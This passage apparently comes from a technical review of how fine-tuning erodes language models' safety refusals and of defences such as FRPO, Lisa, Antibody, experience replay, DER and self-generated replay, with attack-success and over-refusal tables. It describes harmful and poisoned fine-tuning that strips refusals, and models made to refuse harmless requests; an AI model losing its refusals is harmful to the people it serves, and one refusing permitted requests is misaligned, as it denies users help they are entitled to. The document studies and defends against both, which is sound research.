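| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

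The paper concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but the table shows two exceptions. The harmfulness score of Llama with LoRA fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after training on either summaries or maths. These exceptions matter for a theory that the damage is "structurally inevitable", although the theory predicts damage only where its three conditions hold.

The researchers then tried to predict these ratings from the weights. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails and computed an overlap score for each fine-tuned model,

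ΔWᵀ F ΔW,

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, written as one long vector and compressed to 4,096 numbers by a random projection. A high score means that the weights moved a long way in directions that matter for safety. The Fisher matrix did have a few dominant eigenvalues, as condition 1 requires.

With full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The deliberately chosen Alpaca examples raised Llama's harmfulness rating to 3.70, but their overlap scores didn't clearly stand out from those of the harmless group. Qwen's result on school maths also fits this pattern poorly, because the paper places that dataset in the low-overlap group but it raised the harmfulness rating from 1.24 to 3.42.

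With LoRA, the overlap score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't contain, or that curvature matters more when updates must be low-rank. Either would be a problem in practice because LoRA is widely used. The score also can't be computed until the model has been fine-tuned, because the formula needs ΔW, although the paper presents it as a way to assess risk using only the fine-tuning dataset and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. It could therefore save developers the work of safety testing, but they would still have to train the model.

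None of this tests the fourth-power law. The overlap score measures where the weights ended up, not whether curvature moved them there. The team never estimated γ, because the second derivatives required too much computation, and they report harmfulness only at the end of training. Plotting the safety loss at successive checkpoints would show the exponent without an estimate of γ, so this gap should be fairly easy to fill.

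### Looking for flat solutions

If curvature turns small movements into large losses, a developer could try to reduce the curvature before fine-tuning starts. Continual-learning researchers had this idea well before anyone applied it to refusals. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, approximated the forgetting of an old task as

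½ΔwᵀHΔw ≤ ½λ_max‖Δw‖²,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old task's loss, λ_max is its largest eigenvalue and Δw is the later change in the weights. Forgetting falls if later training moves the weights less or if the old solution is flatter. They aimed for both with ordinary settings: dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), small batches, and a high learning rate that decays from task to task.

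In a two-task test on digits with shuffled pixels, average forgetting was 19.4 when neither task used these settings, 12.5 when only the second did, 4.8 when only the first did, and 1.6 when both did. Most of the benefit therefore came from using them on the first task, which the network later had to remember. After 20 such tasks, average accuracy was 80.1% with these settings, 70.7% with EWC and 72.4% with replay, though the replay method could store only one example per class from each task.

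For language models, the best evidence is about general ability rather than refusals. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions whose neighbours also have low loss, but roughly doubles the computation per step.

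To save compute, the team used SAM only for a late, 50-billion-token stage of training OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower than the standard version on a set of general tests (42.9 against 43.2). SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after maths training and by 35% after instruction tuning, but did not reduce it after training on music data. In smaller models, SAM followed by EWC worked better than EWC alone.

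Watts and colleagues also checked the explanation and found that, in a model with 60 million weights, SAM lowered the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning took. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage there, so lowering that estimate was a reasonable goal. For a confident refusal, the formula can badly underestimate the damage, as the earlier two-way choice showed.

This makes it risky to judge how durable refusals are by the curvature at a single point. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, safety training reduced the largest safety Fisher eigenvalues by about a factor of 100 in most layers, but the models still lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The curvature was low at the aligned weights but evidently did not stay low over the distance that fine-tuning covered. Sharpness-aware updates during fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate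 in the same experiments, but the protection weakened with 5,000 examples.

### FRPO: training for the worst nearby model

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, build the distance into safety training and measure it by the model's answers instead of its weights. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model whose safety reward stays high even after the worst change that later fine-tuning could make within a set limit. If π is the model being trained, Q a possible later version and r the reward, FRPO maximises

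min_Q E_Q[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ.

The second term keeps π close to π_ref, the model it started from. The limit ρ applies on average over prompts, so Q may change a lot on some of them.

Simulating every possible Q would be hopeless, but the minimum has a simple form. The worst version takes the answers π already gives and shifts probability towards those with low rewards, in proportion to exp(−r/τ). Up to a constant, the objective for each prompt becomes

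−τ log E_π[exp(−r/τ)],

where a smaller τ (which the paper calls λ) puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, and another earns 1 in 95% of its answers and 0 in the rest. The second has the better average, 0.95. At τ = 0.2, however, its robust score is only 0.58, and FRPO prefers the consistent model. When τ is very large, the objective is simply the average reward. FRPO then matches GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each compares with the group's average. The robust version takes no extra computation.

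The safety training used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. A separate reward for helpful answers to the harmless prompts discouraged over-refusal, and this reward ended slightly higher with FRPO than with GRPO. The team adjusted β so that both methods moved the models about equally far from the originals. They then fine-tuned all the models' weights on Alpaca or school maths, with no safeguard.

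After both kinds of fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more HarmBench requests than the GRPO models. After maths training, the difference was larger for Mistral, whose refusals weakened more quickly. FRPO also kept a higher safety reward than GRPO combined with SAM, which suggests that flatness in the model's answers is more useful here than flatness in its weights. However, a Llama 3 model that another team had trained to answer unsafe requests incoherently stayed safer after maths training than the FRPO version of Qwen.

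FRPO protected safety without making the model learn less from fine-tuning. Mistral's maths accuracy after fine-tuning was 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, and scores on general knowledge and coding were nearly identical. In 48 further runs on Mistral, with different datasets, learning rates and numbers of trained weights, FRPO kept a higher safety reward throughout. When the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, however, the settings that kept the model safest made it slightly less helpful.

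The clearest numbers come from an experiment without refusals. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples.

| Maths training | Maths before | Maths after | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, τ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, τ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, τ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
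| FRPO, τ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

At the best setting, FRPO prevented more than 70% of the loss and barely reduced coding performance. GRPO and FRPO looked equally good before the second stage, so a developer who tested only the finished maths model would have seen no reason to choose one over the other.

### How large a change does FRPO cover?

Sabbaghi and colleagues found that most of their fine-tuning runs changed the model by a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and that helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3. They put this range into an approximate formula for the best setting, τ = σ/√(2ρ), where ρ is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With σ = 0.07, the formula gives a τ of 0.09 to 0.35, which includes the value that worked best, 0.2.

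The match is less convincing than it looks because, in the derivation, ρ limits the divergence over a whole answer, not per token. For answers of 100 tokens, ρ would be 100 times as large and the predicted τ a tenth as large. The formula may still be a useful rule of thumb, but the experiments support the chosen value better than the theory does.

The limit also allows a complete loss of refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, and fine-tuning makes it comply 90% of the time without changing how it words either kind of answer. The KL divergence is about 5.9 for the whole answer, or 0.06 per token over 100 tokens. This is well inside the range the team considered normal, so staying within the limit can't guarantee safety. FRPO makes bad answers rarer to begin with, so fine-tuning has to change the model more to bring them back.

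FRPO's practical advantage is that a developer could apply it once and then release the weights, without relying on whoever fine-tunes the model. But the later training data in these experiments were harmless, and poisoned data uploaded by customers would be a harder test.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use flatness against poisoned data more directly. Before fine-tuning, they train the model to refuse while also flattening the loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Their measure of sharpness is

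L_harm(θ) − min_φ L_harm(φ),

where φ ranges over weights close to θ. A large value means that a small change could make harmful answers much more likely. A small value, combined with a high L_harm, puts the model on a plateau where harmful answers are unlikely and poisoned examples produce only weak gradients. The provider needs a collection of harmful answers to do this, and those in the customer's data may be different.

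The gradients are weak only while the model remains on the plateau. Nguyen and colleagues warn that defences fixed before fine-tuning may not withstand many training steps or a high learning rate. They therefore add a safeguard during fine-tuning that gives less weight to examples that appear harmful according to the aligned model. This safeguard also requires a provider who controls the training.

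## How well does replaying stored safety examples work?

Replay is much simpler than Antibody or SafeGrad. The provider keeps training the model on stored safety examples while it learns the customer's task. This can bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests, depending on which examples the provider stores and what the model is trained to match on them.

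### Mixing the two datasets

The basic version adds N_safe safety examples to N_user customer examples and shuffles them together. If every example counts equally, training minimises

(N_user L_user + N_safe L_safe) / (N_user + N_safe),

so the weight on safety is just its share of the data.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this mixture, which later papers call SafeInstr. They trained LLaMA-7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Adding 100 examples reduced harmfulness somewhat, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, with no loss on general tests. But with 2,000, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 requests from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

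Strictly speaking, this was not replay. LLaMA-7B had no safety training to forget, so the examples taught it to refuse for the first time.

### Lisa takes turns

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, kept the datasets separate and alternated between them, with 100 steps on safety data followed by 900 on the customer's. Alternation did little for safety when the safety data got so few steps. The researchers noticed that the weights moved a long way during each turn, so Lisa penalises that movement. It minimises

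L_safe(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_prev‖² during a safety turn and

L_user(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_prev‖² during a customer turn,

where θ_prev is the weights at the end of the previous turn and ρ is the strength of the penalty.

The researchers aligned a Llama-2-7B model themselves, then fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. The table averages the results over five proportions of harmful examples, from 0% to 30%.

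| Training | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Safety data mixed in | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Distance penalty only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa (alternation and penalty) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The model gave harmful answers to about 34% of the requests even when it trained on safety data alone, so these rates are less alarming than they look.

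The distance penalty did more for safety than the safety data. Used alone, it is an L2 penalty applied equally to all weights, which EWC was meant to improve on, and it lowered accuracy by 8 points. In Lisa, the reference point θ_prev moves after every turn, so the weights can move far over many turns. This probably explains why Lisa had higher task accuracy than the penalty alone but was less safe. Without the penalty, alternating between safety and task data was slightly worse than mixing them.

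### Matching scores instead of text

Continual-learning researchers call the plain mixture experience replay (ER) and the stored examples a buffer. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) found that ER did better on image classification than many methods that were more elaborate. They then improved on ER by storing the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each option before converting them to probabilities. Logits carry more information than a label because they can show, for example, that the network also gave a fairly high score to 3 when classifying a particular image of a 2.

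One formula covers all the variants. For a stored request x with answer y and logits z, the loss is

L_user(θ) − β log p(y | x; θ) + α‖z − h_θ(x)‖²,

where h_θ(x) is the current model's logits and the last two terms are averages over the buffer. ER uses only the β term, which raises the probability of the stored answer. Dark experience replay (DER) uses only the α term, which holds the logits where they were. DER++ uses both.

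The DER term rises more than the ER term when a confident refusal begins to weaken. In the two-way choice used earlier for EWC, suppose the score for refusing falls from 6.9 to 5.9. The probability of refusing drops only from 99.9% to 99.7%, so the ER term barely changes, but the squared error in DER goes from 0 to 1. DER can therefore resist the change before it shows up in the model's answers. The effect is weaker in a real language model if the error is averaged over tens of thousands of possible tokens.

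Buzzega and colleagues added the stored labels in DER++ because their buffer filled during training, and some of the logits came from a network that was still performing badly. That reason doesn't apply when a provider records the logits of a finished, aligned model before fine-tuning. The stored answers then teach the model responses it might not have given by itself.

### Three tasks in six orders

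Ruellan and Benavides-Prado switched each term on or off to separate these two effects, which gave four kinds of training: plain, ER, DER and DER++. All the replay runs used the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a helpful answer with a harmless request that looks like an attempt to trick the model. The team shuffled all 500 into each task's 5,000 examples, so replay made up one-eleventh of the data.

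The results depend partly on how the researchers built the buffer. They kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. For ER, they took the answers from the dataset, not from the model. For DER, they used the original model's logits even in the second and third tasks, so a small loss of safety in one round could not become part of the target for the next, as it can in SafeAnchor.

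Without replay, fine-tuning on the three harmless tasks weakened refusals regardless of the order. Averaged over all six orders, Mistral's ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's rose to 33.5%. The table shows the final ASR for each order.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, plain | Mistral, DER++ | Llama, plain | Llama, DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
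| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |

Both models ended up least safe when the science questions came last. When the same questions came first, they did little damage to Llama, raising its ASR only to 10.4%. A dataset that looks safe in a single-task test may therefore do much more harm to a model that has already been fine-tuned on other tasks. The damage doesn't always accumulate, though. In one order, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% after the second task to 57.9% after the third, which was code. The order of the tasks made little difference with DER++.

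### Supplied refusals against old logits

The main comparison covers the first three orders in the table. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest and on a harder set from OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8%, 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8%, 72.4% |
| Plain | 69.6% | 2.8%, 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5%, 11.1% |
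| ER | 1.0% | 28.0%, 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9%, 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% | 7.9%, 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5%, 74.9% |
| DER++ | 7.1% | 17.3%, 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5%, 72.3% |

ER made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but also made it refuse two-thirds of the hard harmless requests. DER left both models behaving much as they did at the start, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

The loss functions explain much of this. Like SafeGrad's KL loss, the DER term is zero when fine-tuning begins, and it pulls the model back only once the customer's data have moved it. It can make the model safer than it was only by accident. The ER term is positive from the first step, since even a model that already refuses a request would word its refusal differently from the one in WildJailbreak.

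The buffer contained only harmful requests that Mistral already refused, so ER did not change which of them Mistral refused. ER mainly made one style of refusal more probable, and this apparently spread to the HarmBench requests that Mistral used to answer and to many harmless ones. DER trained on the same buffer but left Mistral's bad behaviour on other requests almost unchanged.

So distillation preserves whatever the starting model does, good or bad, while supervised replay teaches new behavior. "Preserving safety" is therefore a slightly misleading name for supervised replay. This is consistent with DER's strong results in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, who had first trained their models to refuse. A provider with a model like Mistral would do better to fix its refusals before offering it for fine-tuning than to rely on replay both to teach refusals and to preserve them.

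Combining the two terms helped Llama more clearly than Mistral. Llama's ASR was about the same with DER++ as with ER, and its over-refusal on XSTest fell by more than half. Mistral's ASR was 6 points higher with DER++ than with ER, and it still refused 60.5% of the hard harmless requests. The two terms' effects on ASR aren't additive. Adding the ER term lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points without distillation and by 39.6 points with it. For Llama the reductions were 37.1 and 3.5 points, but DER had already brought its ASR down to 4.9%, so there was little left to remove. The researchers gave both terms a weight of 1 and didn't try other settings, which might offer a better compromise.

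The contrast between ER and DER seems reliable. Across three random seeds for one order, the standard deviation of ASR was at most 2.5 points. A control with the same batches and number of updates as replay, but no replay loss, differed from plain fine-tuning by at most 3.3 points. Gemma-2-9B, tested in full on one order, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. However, these results cover only harmless fine-tuning data and direct requests, and automated judges did all the scoring.

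### Why task scores miss the cost

A customer who checked only the task scores would see almost no difference between these models. After the third task, Mistral's average score on code was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Replay slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks, to at most 1.2 points from up to 2.3 with plain fine-tuning.

The tests consist of requests for code, German summaries and answers to science questions. Hardly any of these resemble a harmful request, so a model that refuses two-thirds of borderline questions can score as well as one that refuses 4% of them. The hard set, however, exaggerates the problem, since most users seldom ask borderline questions. But a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder would quickly notice the difference between the two models.

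The measured effect on refusals also depends on the test. Llama already refused most of the hard set before fine-tuning, so ER could not raise its refusal rate much there. On XSTest, ER raised Llama's refusal rate fivefold.

Like replay, Safe LoRA can increase over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their plain fine-tuned models, Llama's ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its over-refusal on the hard set rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. With the same setting, Mistral's ASR rose slightly, to 72.4%. A stricter setting lowered it to 50.4% in the one order they tried.

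### The refusal direction after replay

The same study measured how closely each model's "refusal direction" matched the starting model's. This direction is the average internal state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. They also removed the direction from the model's internal states and recorded how many refusals disappeared.

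| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: refusals removed | Llama: cosine | Llama: refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 42% | 1.00 | 69% |
| Plain | 0.74 | −29% | 0.89 | 65% |
| ER | 0.72 | 19% | 0.83 | 6% |
| DER | 0.98 | 32% | 0.995 | 71% |
| DER++ | 0.96 | 30% | 0.99 | 54% |

(The negative figure means that removing the direction made Mistral refuse more. It refused only 15% of the requests beforehand, so a few extra refusals make a large percentage.)

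The direction turned by about the same amount in plain Mistral and the ER version, even though plain Mistral complied with most harmful requests and the ER version complied with almost none. DER preserved the direction almost perfectly, but Mistral still tended to answer harmful requests. A developer therefore can't judge safety by checking that the direction is intact.

The result for ER on Llama is the most surprising. Removing the direction took away most of the original model's refusals but only 6% of the refusals after ER, so these no longer depended on that direction. They may depend on another direction, or on the same kind of direction in a different layer. The team doesn't claim to know which, since it tested one layer per model, with 60 requests.

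### How many examples are enough?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500 examples throughout, so their study doesn't show how the number of examples affects safety. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and varied the number of added safety examples from 50 to 1,000, using data from Bianchi and colleagues. They reported an attack success rate (ASR) of about 58% without any safety examples. The table gives the ASR for three ways of choosing the examples.

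| Safety examples | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.7% | 38.7% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Equal numbers per type of harm | 49.5% | 37.1% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Equal numbers, refusals only | 46.9% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 examples, about 1.2% of the data. Over-refusal kept growing with the number of examples, so the last few hundred were not worth adding.

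A model that already reliably refuses harmful requests needs fewer stored safety examples. With 100 random safety examples, Pham and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.83 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 1.80 for the pretrained version, on a scale from 0 to 4. When Alssum and colleagues cut the buffer for their aligned Llama-2 model from 250 examples to 50, the attack success rate with dark experience replay (DER) rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, even though a tenth of the customer's data was harmful.

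### Choosing the examples

The last row of the table shows Pham and colleagues' behaviour-aware sampling. They sorted safety examples into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. With 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Choosing only those, spread evenly over the types of harm, lowered ASR by about 7 points compared with random choice at 100 or 150 examples, but by less than 1 point at 1,000. The paper's abstract reports that the method reduced harmfulness by up to 41% with 0.05% extra data, but the result that matches this reduction used 100 examples for 20,000 instructions, which is 0.5%.

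Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide...") than examples phrased as instructions did.

Replaying poorly chosen safety examples can leave a model less safe than replaying none. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from either BeaverTails or Aegis, another public dataset. The table shows the average ASR.

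| Choice of safety examples | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| At random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Longest answers | 50.2% | 53.7% |
| Refusals only, equal numbers per type of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy data. A likely cause is the second type of example that Pham and colleagues describe, a careful answer to a harmful request, because it still trains the model to begin by answering. Choosing the longest answers caused a similar increase, even with the better dataset. If safety depends mostly on the first few tokens, a long answer that doesn't open with a refusal is a bad example even if the rest is responsible.

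DataRx prefers requests that the model currently gets wrong. The method first averages the model's internal states over 100 refusals (C_r) and over 100 compliant answers (C_c). For any request and answer, with internal state h, it then computes

cos(h, C_r) − cos(h, C_c),

averaged over the layers. A high value means that the answer resembles a refusal. DataRx computes this value for the stored refusal and for the model's own answer to the same request, and picks the examples where the gap is largest. When the researchers ranked examples by the stored refusal alone, ASR with Aegis data was 3.4%, compared with 0.7% when they used the gap.

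This seems to conflict with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's result. Their buffer contained only requests the model already refused, but it still reduced Mistral's ASR to 1.0%. However, they used one safety example for every ten task examples, ten times as many as in the DataRx tests. Careful selection probably matters most when the buffer is small, as it did for Pham and colleagues.

The advice also shouldn't apply to DER. If the original model complies with a request, its logits give the refusal a low probability, so training to match them would preserve the compliance. A DER buffer should therefore contain requests the original model handles well, while an ER buffer can usefully include its failures. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

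### Adding harmless look-alikes

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to store harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of these requests in the buffer from 30% to 50% for Mistral with DER++, in two of the six orders. Over-refusal on the hard set fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Over-refusal on XSTest improved by under 2 points, so the added examples helped mainly with requests similar to them.

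Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found a larger effect in safety training that didn't include a customer's task. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on "jailbreaks", harmful requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions, paired with safe answers the model had generated. Some runs used the jailbreaks that most often succeeded against the model, and others used a random selection from the same pool. The mixed runs added one harmless look-alike for each jailbreak.

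| Training | ASR | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random, with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Without look-alikes, the model refused about a third of ordinary requests, so over-refusal isn't always confined to borderline questions. Adding look-alikes reversed more than half of this increase in refusals but raised ASR by a few points, and refusals stayed well above their original level. In the mixed runs, the hardest jailbreaks made the model safer than random ones did, but over-refusal on look-alikes was 19 points higher. In the DataRx results, over-refusal also generally rose as safety improved.

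There is no agreed ratio for mixing the examples. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 over-refusal examples, and 1,200 of each gave the best balance. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The developers greatly increased the number of refusals without adding general data, so the general data's share of the mixture fell from 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in a crisis until the developers added more examples of such requests. Their tests at this stage used only 34 harmless requests, so the numbers are rough, but the results suggest that a provider who enlarges the refusal part of a buffer should enlarge the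 rest too.

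## Can a model's own responses replace stored safety data?

People who fine-tune a model rarely have the safety data its developer used. Of the four models in *GR-SAP*, only OLMo 2 came with its training data. Public collections are a risky substitute, as the DataRx results with BeaverTails showed. But an aligned model can write refusals, so a provider could have it generate the safety examples before fine-tuning starts, a method called self-generated replay.

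### Making the examples

*GR-SAP* first prompts the model to write harmful requests. The prompt contains a claim that the model once refused a request about, for example, theft, and an instruction to repeat that request. It also supplies the opening words of the reply, so the model only has to fill in the request. Doing this 512 times for each of 38 kinds of harm gives 19,456 requests. Filters then discard near-duplicates, off-topic requests, and those with unusually high or low perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model).

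The untouched model then answers the remaining requests, and a separate guardrail model checks the answers. If an answer is unsafe, the method prompts the model with the request again, adding that the request is harmful and asking for a refusal. The refusal replaces the unsafe answer. These examples make up a tenth of the fine-tuning data. Producing them takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the provider can reuse them for other customers.

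The KL divergence between the original safety data and the generated data is the sum of two terms:

KL(D_orig ‖ D_gen) + E_x KL(μ(· | x) ‖ p(· | x; θ)).

The first term compares the requests in the two datasets. The second compares the original answers, μ, with the model's own answers to the same requests, and should be small because safety training fitted the model to μ. The first term isn't guaranteed to be small, and it is infinite if the original data include a kind of request that the model never generates. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, OLMo 2's generated requests scored 0.46 against the originals, and requests and answers together scored 0.65. Three public datasets averaged 0.29 for requests and 0.24 for requests and answers together. The paper calls the difference in requests minimal, but 0.46 seems too low for that description.

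### Why a model's own wording disturbs it less

Training pushes hardest on tokens the model finds improbable. If a token has probability p, one example pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to two refusals of the same request:

| Own refusal | p | 1 − p | Someone else's refusal | p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.97 | 0.03 | Sorry | 0.02 | 0.98 |
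| can't | 0.95 | 0.05 | this | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| help | 0.90 | 0.10 | request | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| with | 0.99 | 0.01 | is | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| that | 0.96 | 0.04 | unsafe | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total | | 0.23 | | | 3.73 |

The second refusal pushes about 16 times as hard, although the model already refuses and only the style differs. (The effect on the weights also depends on how strongly each weight affects the scores, so 16 is only a rough guide.)

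Over many samples, even the small pushes cancel. If 97% of the model's answers to this request start with "I", then 97% of its samples push the score for "I" up by 0.03 and the other 3% push it down by 0.97, so the average push is exactly zero. Once fine-tuning has changed the model, the pushes no longer cancel, and they move it back towards its old answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on a model's own samples has the same average gradient as a KL penalty towards the original model. Self-generated replay is therefore similar to the logit matching in DER, but noisier, whereas refusals written by others produce a nonzero average push from the first step.

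In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) compared training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset's answers with training it on its own. For a set of coding problems, the dataset's answers had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.16 for correct answers written by the model. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.86. Performance on other tasks fell by an average of 35% after training on the dataset's answers but rose by 3% after training on the model's own answers.

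The team then trained on the dataset's answers, skipping every token with a perplexity above 2.5. Performance on other tasks barely changed (−0.2%), so the predictability of the text seems to matter, not who wrote it. Skipping tokens also cut data preparation from 16.8 GPU hours to 4.5 minutes. But it might be a bad idea for safety examples. When a model wrongly answers a harmful request, the first word of the correct refusal is improbable, and skipping it would remove the most important part of the example.

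### Results for general ability

Self-generated replay for language models began with ordinary tasks. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had the base model write new examples after seeing two old ones. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers, and a clustering step picked a varied set to replay. They trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks in a row, with 2,000 examples each, and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. The final average score was 19.0 without replay, 50.3 when they replayed a tenth of the real data, and 52.2 with self-synthesized rehearsal. Training on all five tasks together gave 53.1.

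Real requests also worked better with answers from the latest model than with their original answers, which fits the argument about wording. The method still needed 1% of the old data to show the model what to write. The study did not measure refusals.

Marek and colleagues used no old examples. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a text and had it generate the rest. Then they fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With a KL penalty on the self-generated text, the model kept almost all its accuracy on science and general-knowledge questions. The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data, but training on that text with the usual loss caused more forgetting than using no replay.

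This prompt-free version probably wouldn't preserve refusals. The paper's printed samples begin like a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script, and such text rarely contains a harmful request for the model to refuse. The method also failed when a model had no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English. Most experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, so it is unclear how close today's chat models are to that limit.

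### Results for refusals

*GR-SAP* directly tested self-generated replay on refusals. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless tasks, including maths and medical questions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over four sets of safety requests. The rates after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

| Safety data added | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
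|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6% | 3.7% | 12.4% | 37.3% |
| None | 1.0% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Aegis | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Original data | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| Self-generated | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

Self-generated examples were the only kind that helped all four models. They worked as well as the original data on OLMo 2, but that was an easy test, because fine-tuning without any safety data raised OLMo 2's ASR by less than half a point. Most task scores changed by less than a point, but Mistral's accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

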